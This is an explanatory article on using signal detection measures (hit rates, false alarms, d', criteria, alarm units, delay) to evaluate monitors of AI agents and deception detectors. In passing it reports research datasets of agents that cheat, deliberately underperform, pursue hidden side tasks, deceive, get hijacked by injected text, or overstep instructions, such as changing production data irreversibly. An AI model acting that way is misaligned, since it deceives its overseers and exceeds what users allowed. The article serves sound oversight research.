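# Signal detection measures for AI detectors and monitors: hit rates, false alarms, d-prime and ROC curves

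## What hits, false alarms and thresholds are

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, such as whether an echo on a radar screen is an aircraft or whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. It measures separately how well an observer (a person or a machine) distinguishes the two kinds of case and how readily the observer says yes. A plain count of correct answers mixes these together. Engineers worked on the problem for radar and other electronics, psychologists adopted the theory in the 1950s to study the senses, and researchers now apply it to systems that monitor AI models for misuse and misbehaviour.

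A detector is any system that sorts cases into "signal" and "no signal". A monitor is a detector that watches an AI system's inputs, reasoning, internal activations or actions.

Suppose a company runs AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. The company wants a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent does something harmful, and it tests a candidate on 1,200 trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Reviewers have already classified 200 of the trajectories as bad and 1,000 as benign. The monitor flags 160 of the bad trajectories and 50 of the benign ones.

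| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad trajectory (positive) | 160 hits | 40 misses | 200 |
| Benign trajectory (negative) | 50 false alarms | 950 correct rejections | 1,000 |
| Total | 210 | 990 | 1,200 |

A positive is a case that actually has the property the monitor is meant to detect, and a negative is a case that lacks it. The hit rate, H, is the share of positives that the monitor flags, here 160 out of 200, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of negatives that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 0.05. Given these totals, the right-hand cells of the table follow from the left-hand ones, since a monitor that flags 160 of 200 positives must miss the other 40. H and F therefore describe the whole table except for the numbers of positives and negatives tested.

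Each rate is calculated within one row, so neither depends on how many bad and benign trajectories the company collected. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines how language models judge whether a text is AI-written, relies on this property because its AI and human texts are unequal in number. The percentage of correct verdicts does depend on the mix. The monitor above gets 1,110 of 1,200 trajectories right, or 92.5%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would get 83%. If there were only 10 bad trajectories beside the 1,000 benign ones, a monitor that never raised an alarm would get 99%.

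The false-alarm rate is also easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 50 of the 210 alarms are false, which is 24%. Unlike the false-alarm rate, that share changes with the mix of cases.

### The same rates under other names

Several fields developed this table separately and use different names for its parts. Landy matches the psychologist's terms to those of hypothesis testing and medicine in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter for social and behavioural scientists. Machine learning uses another set of terms.

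| Share, with the example's value | Psychology | Medicine | Statistics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged, 0.80 | hit rate | sensitivity | power | recall, true positive rate |
| Positives not flagged, 0.20 | miss rate | 1 − sensitivity | Type II error rate (β) | false negative rate |
| Negatives flagged, 0.05 | false-alarm rate | 1 − specificity | Type I error rate (α) | false positive rate |
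| Negatives not flagged, 0.95 | correct-rejection rate | specificity | 1 − α | true negative rate |

"Sensitivity" means the hit rate in medicine, but in psychology it usually means d' (read "d-prime"), which combines the hit and false alarm rates into the distance between the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a psychology paper on how people respond to things they fail to notice, defines sensitivity as d', as does *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models decide to act.

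A "sensitivity" of 0.80 could be a hit rate, which a very good detector can have, or a d', which would be poor. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a detector with a d' of 0.80 would catch only about 20% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Work on AI monitors borrows terms from medicine, psychology and machine learning, so readers should check which formula a paper uses for "sensitivity" before comparing its figures with others.

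### Evidence and the threshold

The theory explains the errors in the table by representing the amount of evidence the detector gets in each case as a single number. Landy describes someone on a foggy street at night who hears steps and sees a faint outline, which together give a stronger or weaker impression that a person is approaching. The impression tends to be stronger when somebody is there, but it varies between occasions even when the facts are the same, partly because both the fog and the observer's nervous system vary.

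A monitor of AI agents has much the same problem, because some harmful trajectories look routine and some benign ones look alarming, such as when an agent deletes a directory at the user's request. Plotting how often each amount of evidence occurs among the negatives, and again among the positives, gives two overlapping humps on the same axis, with the positives further to the right.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. The doctor can decide consistently by setting a threshold, say 30, and calling every eye at or above it diseased. The hit rate is the proportion of diseased eyes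 with readings at or above 30, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of normal eyes with such readings.

No threshold in this example avoids all errors. With a threshold of 10, the doctor finds every diseased eye but also flags every normal eye with a pressure of 10 or more. Raising the threshold to just above 40 eliminates the false alarms but leaves every diseased eye with a lower reading untreated.

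A lower (more lenient) threshold requires less evidence, so it produces more hits and more false alarms, while a higher (stricter) one produces fewer of both. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer screening, where the evidence is an estimated probability of cancer. A threshold of 0.05 might yield a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, and lowering it to 0.02 might raise these to 0.95 and 0.50. Screening at the lower threshold would then find 15 more of every 100 cancers but wrongly flag 30 more of every 100 women without cancer. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which the two rates don't measure.

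The same reasoning applies to the agent monitor. If its scores form two bell curves of equal width, a stricter threshold that cut the false alarms from 50 to 10 would also cut the hits from 160 to about 113. A more lenient threshold that raised the false alarms to 100 would raise the hits to about 177. The monitor separates bad from benign equally well in all three cases, and only the threshold differs. To get more hits without more false alarms, the company needs better evidence, meaning bad and benign scores that overlap less.

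The two distributions are usually assumed to be bell curves of equal width, though Ashby and Wenger (2023) point out in *Statistical Decision Theory* that the theory allows distributions of any shape. Under this assumption, d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centres. Psychologists also use "criterion" for the threshold itself.

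A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot test the model, because the model has two free quantities and can reproduce any two rates exactly. Its support comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. According to Ashby and Wenger, thousands of applications have shown that making a signal stronger or weaker mostly changes d', while changing the rewards and penalties for different answers mostly changes the threshold. This evidence concerns human observers.

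The evidence for language models is newer and more limited. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats a refusal as an alarm and an unsafe request as a positive. It found that changing the system prompt (the standing instructions given before the user's message) affected how readily models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. A developer who looked only at refusals of unsafe requests could easily mistake a change in readiness to refuse for a change in the ability to tell the requests apart, because a model that refuses more requests of every kind also refuses more unsafe ones.

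*Represented but misread* tests the theory more directly on language models. It shifts the bias by swapping the order of the two possible answers, and by telling the model that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Neither change should affect the separation between AI and human texts. If d' moved along with the bias, that would be evidence against using the two measures as independent descriptions of a model's judgment.

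### Where the theory came from

Ashby and Wenger trace the vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms to the Second World War, when a crew might have to decide whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already distinguished the two kinds of error in their work on hypothesis testing, where a Type I error corresponds to a false alarm and a Type II error to a miss.

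Groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan brought the two lines of work together in the early 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) described the basic problem, in which an observer receives a varying voltage over a set interval and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They asked what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out.

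Two psychologists at Michigan, Tanner and Swets (1954), then applied the approach to human observers in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, which dealt with people looking for a light against a uniformly lit background. Their companion paper of the same year, *The human use of information*, reported two experiments in which observers came close to the behaviour that would maximise their expected gain. The older view held that the senses have a fixed threshold, below which a person perceives nothing. In the new theory, the observer chooses the threshold and can change it when the stakes or the odds change.

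David Green joined Tanner and Swets as an undergraduate, as he recalls in *A homily on signal detection theory* (2020). His book with Swets, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), became a standard reference, and papers on language models still cite it for the basic model. Swets spent much of his later career on diagnosis. By 2000 he and his co-authors were arguing that one method could be used to predict violence among psychiatric patients, screen blood for HIV and find cracks in aircraft wings, because all of these require yes-or-no decisions on ambiguous evidence. They complained that the method was almost unknown in many fields that could use it.

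### Detectors used on AI systems

Five kinds of detector are common in work on AI. For signal detection, the most important difference among them is that some give each case a graded score, on which the user can set a threshold, while others return only yes or no.

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model or a person wrote a passage. They generally compute a graded score, even when the user sees only a label. A general-purpose language model can also serve as a detector. *Represented but misread* extracts a graded value from each model's judgment, with zero as the natural threshold between answering "AI" and "human".

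Activation probes are small classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an output. A probe is often little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, so its score falls on a continuous scale rather than being just a yes or no.

Input classifiers estimate whether a user's request is harmful before the main model answers it. Most compute a probability of harm and block the request if it passes a preset threshold, so an outside tester may see only the final decision. The main model can also screen out harmful requests without a separate classifier, by refusing them. Each response is then either a refusal or not, so *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* obtains one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for each combination of model and test condition.

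Language-model judges read the transcript of another model's work and give a verdict on it. *trajectory-judge* (2026), for example, collects 2,000 verdicts on 400 labelled agent trajectories. A judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gives no score to set a threshold on, but it can often supply one if the prompt asks how confident it is. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) treats each level of confidence as a separate threshold. A ten-point scale of suspicion gives nine possible thresholds, but if a judge scores nearly every transcript as a 2 or a 9, most of them will flag nearly the same transcripts.

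Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. They are usually language models themselves and, like other judges, return either a score or only a verdict, depending on the prompt.

A graded score is useful even when a monitor's first results look bad. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests its monitors on 1,882 agent trajectories from a collection built by other researchers, 771 of them failures. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, one monitor detected just 4.8% of the failures, about the same as flagging 5% of all runs at random. But a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about three times in four. If the monitor had returned only yes or no at that threshold, a tester would probably have concluded that it couldn't distinguish these agents' failures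 from their healthy runs. The scores show that a more lenient threshold would catch more failures than random flagging would, though with more false alarms.

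## Deciding what counts as a case, a positive and an alarm

In the earlier example, someone had already defined "bad", chosen who would classify the 1,200 trajectories, picked the benign ones, and decided to count at most one alarm per trajectory. Different decisions would have given different rates for the same monitor. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks evaluators of activation probes to settle such choices before they compute anything, including what the monitor predicts, what information it may use, when it reads that information, and the unit for counting alarms. An evaluator who changes one of these after seeing the results is measuring something different, even if they still call the rate by the same name.

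### The target behaviour

"Harmful" is too vague for two reviewers to apply in the same way. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses two kinds of model judge to study agents that do more than their users asked for. A narrow judge answers one question about one scenario, such as whether the agent tried to make protected content writable or to change it by another route. A broad judge reads the whole transcript and gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how serious the results were.

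Narrow targets are easier to label consistently, but they leave out other harmful actions. The narrow judge counts an agent that respects the protected content but wipes a database as a negative. The broad judge would probably give that agent a high score, but someone must choose a cut-off to turn scores into positives, and reasonable people will choose different ones.

The target also has to match the monitor's purpose. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to warn that an agent's run will fail, and labels each run using the benchmark's verdict on the finished run. The paper also checks 359 runs on retail tasks against five rules about tool use, and finds that 21 of the 265 successful runs broke a rule. A monitor that flagged those 21 runs would score 21 hits if the target were rule-breaking, but 21 false alarms if the target were failure.

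Borderline cases need a rule too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, tells its annotators to count excess resource use only when it is clearly unnecessary, and to treat ambiguous cases as negatives. This rule is defensible, but it affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 benign trajectories in the earlier example were ambiguous and accounted for 20 of the 50 false alarms. Leaving them out would lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3.1% without any change to the monitor. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the narrow judges mark a positive verdict as a "tough call" when the action is close to the boundary. An evaluator can use such marks to report the rates with and without the doubtful cases.

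### Where the labels come from

Evaluators can plant the target behaviour, ask people to review transcripts, or have another model grade them. Most datasets combine these.

An evaluator who plants a failure knows about it without anyone having to notice it. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, catalogued 127 patterns of security incident and had language models write pairs of trajectories for the same task, one of which goes wrong at a known step. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead ran agents in test environments and instructed some of them to complete a hidden side task along with the main one. Those agents really take the actions, but only because they were told to, and unprompted misbehaviour may look different.

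Human reviewers can label behaviour that nobody planted. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released the MALT dataset because it had begun using language models to monitor its own evaluations and had no reliable labels to test those monitors on. The dataset contains manually reviewed transcripts of agents that cheated or deliberately underperformed, with or without being prompted to, along with runs that reviewers confirmed as benign. Manual review is slow, and reviewers don't always agree. Felicia and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 0.82 on the step at which a trajectory went wrong, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They were reviewing planted violations, which ought to be easier to locate than natural ones.

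Grading by a model is much cheaper, and it is often the only practical way to label every step of thousands of runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 to decide which of their agents' steps served the side task. But the grader also makes errors, and these may resemble the errors of the monitor under test.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) combines all three methods. Apollo took real coding sessions from its own work and from a public collection called SWE-chat, and a language model edited a failure into each one. The failures were exposed credentials, ignored instructions, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, and a broader group of safety and security problems. A filter then removed implausible results, leaving 2,904 trajectories.

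Apollo tested how well 16 language models could score these trajectories for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). The editing model was meant to produce a particular severity each time, but the result could differ. Apollo therefore ran every trajectory through a pipeline of several models, which scored, reviewed and corrected over several rounds and had the details of the planted failure. Apollo told the 16 models being tested which type of failure to look for, but not what the editing model had inserted or where. Apollo's staff revised the pipeline until it agreed with them on 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. If those cases also guided the revisions, the figure overstates how often the pipeline would agree with them on new cases.

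Apollo's most important caveat is that the setup is circular. Language models produced the reference severities, so a judge scores well by agreeing with the pipeline, whether or not the pipeline is right. Apollo also found that models from the same family tend to err on the same trajectories, so a pipeline that relied on models from a judge's own family would make that judge look better than it is.

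Evaluators still have to convert severity scores into labels before they can compute a hit rate, and some trajectories fall close to any cut-off. In one of Apollo's examples, a user asked for a bug fix and some tests, and the agent ran the full production pipeline, changing production data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8, though Apollo thought 7 equally justifiable. With a cut-off of 8, a monitor that flags this run scores a hit if the severity is 8 and a false alarm if it is 7. Only 45 of the 2,904 trajectories had a severity of 10, because catastrophes are hard to plant plausibly, so the dataset is of little use for testing how well a monitor detects catastrophes alone.

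### How label errors change the rates

Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example mislabeled 2% of the 1,000 "benign" trajectories, so that 20 of them were actually bad. If the monitor catches 80% of these, as it does other bad trajectories, it flags 16, and the test counts all 16 as false alarms. They account for 1.6 percentage points of the measured 5%. The monitor flagged 34 of the 980 trajectories that really are benign, so its true false-alarm rate is about 3.5%.

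More generally, if a share e of the negatives are mislabelled positives,

measured F = (1 − e) × F + e × H.

The second term sets a minimum for the measured false-alarm rate. If 2% of the cases labeled negative are actually positive, a monitor with a hit rate of 0.80 will have a measured rate of at least 1.6%, and a perfect monitor will have one of 2%. Confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires negatives with a label error rate far below 2%.

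Errors among the positives usually matter less. If 2% of the 200 bad trajectories were really benign, the monitor's true hit rate would be about 0.82 rather than the measured 0.80. Errors among the negatives matter more because a good monitor flags most positives and few negatives, so a few positives mislabelled as negatives add substantially to a small false-alarm rate.

The calculation assumes that the monitor catches mislabelled cases as often as other positives. It probably catches fewer of them, since the reviewers missed these cases and they may well be subtle. The problem is worst when a model did the labelling and the monitor has the same blind spots. If both missed all 20 bad trajectories, the test would record 20 correct rejections. The measured hit rate would stay at 0.80, but the true rate would be 160 out of 220, or 0.73.

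A fair correction requires rereading the negatives that the monitor flagged and a random sample of those it did not flag. In the example, 16 of the 50 flagged negative trajectories turn out to be bad. Moving only those 16 to the positives would raise the hit rate to 176 out of 216, or 0.81, because the 4 bad trajectories among the unflagged negatives would still count as benign.

Estimates of label error need the same scrutiny as the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate a label error rate of 0.74% (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%) for the 163,016 transcripts they train their probes on. They had another model, Claude Fable 5, apply a common definition to the transcripts, and they treated its verdicts as the truth. The figure therefore measures how often two labelling procedures disagree, and it leaves out any mistakes that both make.

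### Why deception is hard to label

Reviewers can usually tell from a log whether an agent deleted a database. Deception is harder to identify because it depends on what the speaker believes and intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks the clearly labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

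A simple habit can produce the same output as a plan. A dog that whines at the door, goes out and then plays may have learned only that whining opens the door. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be responding to the name. A single transcript isn't enough to tell habit from strategy, so a tester would have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts as a plan would.

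Role-play causes a second problem. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was secure, but it wrote the answer as fiction, with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze. MASK's procedure would label this response dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked several models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use, the newer and larger models mostly found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question was leading, and the answers can't show how plausible a model found the scenario before it was asked.

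Prompts can also change what a model believes, if it believes anything. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity under most questioning. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, it almost always dropped its role when told to stop role-playing. Labelling "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore misclassify a sincere mistake.

Some researchers avoid the question of intent by choosing a broader target. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), who built Liars' Bench, define lying as stating something the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this may be a promising approach, though the tester still has to establish what the model believes. They examined an early version of one of the Liars' Bench datasets, in which a user claims that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a biological weapon. The dataset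 labels a wrong answer as deceptive if the model answers correctly without the claim. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset, and other models may respond differently. Still, the case shows that a labelling rule designed around one model's behaviour needs to be checked by hand before it is applied to another model.

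Hollinsworth and colleagues also target "knowing falsehoods". They count a model as believing something if it has clear evidence in the conversation, such as a tool result, if it gives one answer under pressure and the opposite one without it, or if its training required it to learn the fact. The training data consists of cases with clear evidence in the conversation and cases about well-known facts, because these can be labelled from the transcript alone, whichever model produced it.

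Other cases have labels that no reader could recover from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, where the denial is true for one and a lie for the other, and labeled them by how each was trained. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, and their best probe still caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Smith and colleagues point out that training a belief into a model does not always work, so labels based on training need to be verified separately. Because the target is falsehood, a model that misleads its user with carefully chosen true statements counts as a negative.

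A plan to deceive written in the model's reasoning gives a much clearer label. But if testers label only those cases as deceptive, every deception the model did not write down counts as a negative. A detector that caught these unwritten deceptions would appear to raise false alarms, and a detector that only recognised deceptive wording would get an excellent score.

A hit rate on one of these datasets may measure how well the detector finds role-play, obedience to instructions or trained habits rather than deception, though this doesn't show that deception detectors fail.

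### Choosing the negatives

A false-alarm rate is an average over whatever negatives the tester collected, and different kinds of negative can have very different rates. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 benign trajectories in the earlier example are routine and that the monitor flags 18 of them. The other 100, such as authorised deletions, look like misconduct, and the monitor flags 32 of them. The overall rate is 5%, but the tester would have reported 2% using only the routine trajectories and 32% using only the look-alikes.

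Ordinary traffic shows how many alarms the monitor will raise in use, as long as it resembles the traffic the monitor will process. Look-alike cases show whether the monitor responds to the misconduct itself or just to the topics and commands that tend to accompany it. A pooled result depends on how many of each the tester happened to collect, so it is better to report the two separately.

*StepShield* shows how much a monitor can depend on surface features. It pairs each bad trajectory with a clean one in which the agent carries out the same task faithfully. On 108 of these clean trajectories, a monitor made of 847 text-matching rules raised an alarm 77.8% of the time, while a language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, did so 5.6% of the time.

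Felicia and colleagues then used these rates to estimate how many alarms would be false in a larger collection, where about 9% of the negatives are matched counterparts and the rest are independently generated benign runs. This assumes that a monitor flags the independent runs as often as the matched ones. If the independent runs trigger fewer alarms than these look-alikes, as seems likely, the estimate is too high. They could have checked this by running the monitors on the 6,657 independent runs and reporting the false alarm rate for those separately.

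Negatives should also resemble the positives in everything except the target behaviour, since otherwise a detector can succeed by picking up an irrelevant difference. Planted failures are especially likely to introduce such differences. Apollo's editing model sometimes wrote the result of a tool call without the call, which is one reason Apollo filtered the trajectories for plausibility. If such traces remained in the positives and the negatives were unedited sessions, a detector that only picked up sloppy editing would appear to detect misconduct. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against similar shortcuts by balancing their training data between true and false statements and controlling for transcript length and number of messages.

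Real sessions can cause the opposite problem if they already contain misbehaviour that nobody planted. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* deals with this by cutting an existing transcript short and letting the model under test continue it. Its broad judge scores only the actions after the cut.

### The unit of alarm

A monitor may score every token, turn or step of a run. The unit of alarm is the level at which alarms are counted, such as the step, trajectory, task or user. The best unit is usually whatever takes up a reviewer's time or interrupts a user's work. If a reviewer opens one ticket per trajectory, however many of its steps triggered the monitor, the unit is the trajectory.

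Rates grow quickly on the way from small units to large ones. Let p be the chance that the monitor raises an alarm on one step of a benign trajectory. The chance that it stays silent on that step is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, the chance that it stays silent on all n steps is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one false alarm in the trajectory is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

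With a false alarm rate of p = 0.05 per step, a monitor would interrupt about 40% of benign 10-step trajectories (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To interrupt only 5% of benign 20-step trajectories, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

Real steps are seldom independent. A benign trajectory that deals with passwords may look suspicious at every step, while one that formats a spreadsheet never does. Gao gives limits on the rate per trajectory that hold for any dependence between steps. The rate is lowest when the same 5% of trajectories trigger the monitor at every step, which leaves it at p. It is highest when no trajectory triggers the monitor twice, so the chances add up to n × p, with a maximum of 1.

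| Steps in a benign trajectory | Lowest possible rate | Rate if steps are independent | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

For 20 steps, the limits are so wide that the rate per step barely constrains the rate per trajectory. Testing more steps won't help, because the rate per trajectory also depends on how alarms cluster within trajectories. The evaluator has to count the benign trajectories that raise at least one alarm. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that drift from their authorised task, does this by reporting the share of benign trajectories that never raise an alarm.

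Hits compound in the same way, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate must use the same unit. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of all steps at random, which makes it worthless, and is tested on trajectories of 20 steps. It will flag at least one step in 64% of the bad trajectories. If a report counted hits per trajectory but false alarms per step, the monitor would appear useful, with a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both rates are 64% when counted per trajectory.

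Even when the units match, differences in trajectory length can distort the comparison. If the bad trajectories had 20 steps and the benign ones 5, the random monitor would flag 64% of the bad and 23% of the benign. The difference comes entirely from the extra chances to flag the longer trajectories.

Some units contain both positives and negatives. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack an agent. Each unit was a security case in which the agent made up to ten attempts, as a stress test for systems that retry tasks. Of 82 cases, 31 included both safe and unsafe attempts. Gao counted such a case as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the probe and as a hit if any unsafe attempt did, so one case could be both. The resulting rates aren't comparable with the usual rates for a monitor that gives each case a single verdict.

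The choice of unit greatly affected how well one of the probes appeared to perform. Across individual attempts, the probe scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one about 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao classes the test as too small because the plan had required 40 such cases, and the result could be quite different for a system that tries each task once.

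### Delay before the alarm

Many monitors check a run while it is in progress so that someone can stop it. A test of these monitors must include only the information they would have had at the time. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go wrong without any outside attack, cut off its unsafe trajectories after the first risky action and mixed them with unfinished safe ones. The best model's average F1, a score that combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are true, fell from 80.3 on full trajectories to 64.4 on these partial ones.

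In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that raises its alarm at the first step whose score crosses a threshold. They count hits and false alarms once per sequence, and define detection delay as the fraction of the sequence generated by the time of a correct alarm. A correct alarm at step 6 of 20 has a delay of 0.3. The average delay covers only the unsafe sequences that the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches a few glaring cases early and misses everything else will have a short delay. For this reason, the average should be read alongside the hit rate. In their tests on mathematical reasoning, the simple threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions after about half the sequence, while more elaborate monitors caught more of the wrong solutions but much later.

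This definition measures delay from the start of the run, even if nothing went wrong until near the end. Felicia and colleagues measure it from the onset, the first step that breaks the rules. If the onset is at step 9 and the alarm comes at step 11, the delay is 2 steps. If the alarm comes at step 4, the delay is −5, and they count the alarm as false because the agent had not yet done anything wrong. That alarm would be a hit in an ordinary hit rate per trajectory.

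The difference matters much for the text-matching monitor. It flagged 86% of the bad trajectories, but on average 5 steps before the onset. Only 23% of those detections came at the onset or within three steps after it, about what random timing would achieve. The monitor therefore caught roughly 20% of all bad trajectories in time and for a plausible reason. The language-model judge flagged 95%, with 89% of its detections in that same window, or about 85% of all bad trajectories. Its average delay was −0.4 steps, but early false alarms and late detections can cancel out in an average, so its median delay of zero is more informative.

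An alarm before the onset can be correct. Huang and colleagues' monitor is supposed to forecast failure, so an early alert on a run that later fails is a success. They measure lead, which is how early the first alert arrives. On three of their four benchmarks, two older methods caught 81% to 100% of failed runs, but mostly just before the run ended, too late to save much. An evaluator has to say in advance whether the monitor should recognise misconduct or predict it, because that determines whether an early alarm counts as an error or a success.

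Measuring from the onset of a failure also requires finding the onset, which is fairly easy when the evaluator planted the failure. For failures that arise naturally, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites earlier work in which attempts to identify the responsible step afterwards succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a model judge mark the first step that served the side task, and they count every step from there on as a positive, including later steps that serve only the main task. These labels suit their probes, which respond after each step to a question about everything the agent has done so far. If a monitor looked at each action separately, the same labels would count a miss whenever it correctly raised no alarm on one of those later, routine steps.

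## Computing d-prime and the criterion from one pair of rates

Once an evaluator has settled the cases, the labels and the unit of alarm, a test gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Two formulas convert these rates into d' (how far apart the scores of positives and negatives are) and the criterion c (the monitor's bias against raising an alarm).

### Deriving the formulas

We assume that the scores of the negatives and the scores of the positives each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same standard deviation. The units are arbitrary, so we can set the mean of the negatives to zero and measure scores in standard deviations. The mean of the positives is then d'. The monitor raises an alarm on every case that scores above a threshold, t.

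The function z takes a share and returns the point on the standard normal curve below which that share of the distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the distribution lies below the centre, so z(0.50) = 0, and 80% lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above it, so z(0.80) = 0.842. Shares below one half give negative values, such as z(0.05) = −1.645. Spreadsheets usually provide the function as NORM.S.INV.

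The false-alarm rate F is the share of negatives above t. The curve is symmetrical, so the same share lies below −t, which means that z(F) = −t. The hit rate H is the share of positives above t. Their centre is at d', so the same argument gives z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes t:

d' = z(H) − z(F).

The midpoint between the two centres is at d'/2, and c is the distance from there to the threshold, t − d'/2. Substituting for t and d' gives

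c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The monitor in the running example has H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, so d' = 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 and c = −(0.842 − 1.645)/2 = 0.40. A positive c means that the threshold is on the strict side of the midpoint, so the share of positives the monitor misses (20%) is larger than the share of negatives it wrongly flags (5%). At c = 0 the two shares would be equal.

Some authors measure the criterion from a different zero point. Landy uses the centre of the negatives, so his c is the t used above. In his worked example, an observer says yes on 47 of 60 signal trials and 21 of 60 trials without a signal. This gives a d' of 1.17 under either convention, but his c is 0.385 and the midpoint version is −0.20. A reader who mistook his c for the midpoint version would think the observer favoured no, when the observer slightly favoured yes.

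A d' of 2.49 is hard to judge on its own, so the table shows what different d' values would mean for a monitor set to a given false-alarm rate.

| d' | Hit rate at F = 5% | Hit rate at F = 1% | Hit rate at F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The right-hand columns depend heavily on the assumption that the scores form two bell curves with equal spread. This is because they concern the far tail of the negatives, where real scores are most likely to violate that assumption. If the spreads differ, d' changes as the threshold moves.

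### The likelihood ratio at the threshold

Some papers describe the threshold by a likelihood ratio, beta (β), instead of c. At any score x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the positives' curve divided by the height of the negatives' curve. For two normal curves of equal spread, this is

exp(−(x − d')²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(d' × (x − d'/2)).

At the threshold, x − d'/2 is just c, so

ln(β) = c × d'.

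In the example, ln(β) is 0.40 × 2.49, or about 1, so β is about 2.7. A bad trajectory is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as a benign one to score right at the threshold. If c is zero, the threshold is where the two curves cross and β is 1.

Beta is useful for choosing a threshold, because the best threshold for a given base rate and set of costs can be written as a likelihood ratio. But it is a poor measure of how readily a monitor raises alarms. A monitor that flagged 90% of all cases at random would have a d' of zero, so its β would be 1, the same as for a monitor with no bias toward or against flagging. Its c would be −1.28, and the negative value indicates a bias toward flagging.

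### Same d', different accuracy

Suppose the company tests a second monitor on the same 1,200 trajectories, and it flags 190 of the 200 bad ones and 200 of the 1,000 benign ones.

| | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| d' | 2.49 | 2.49 |
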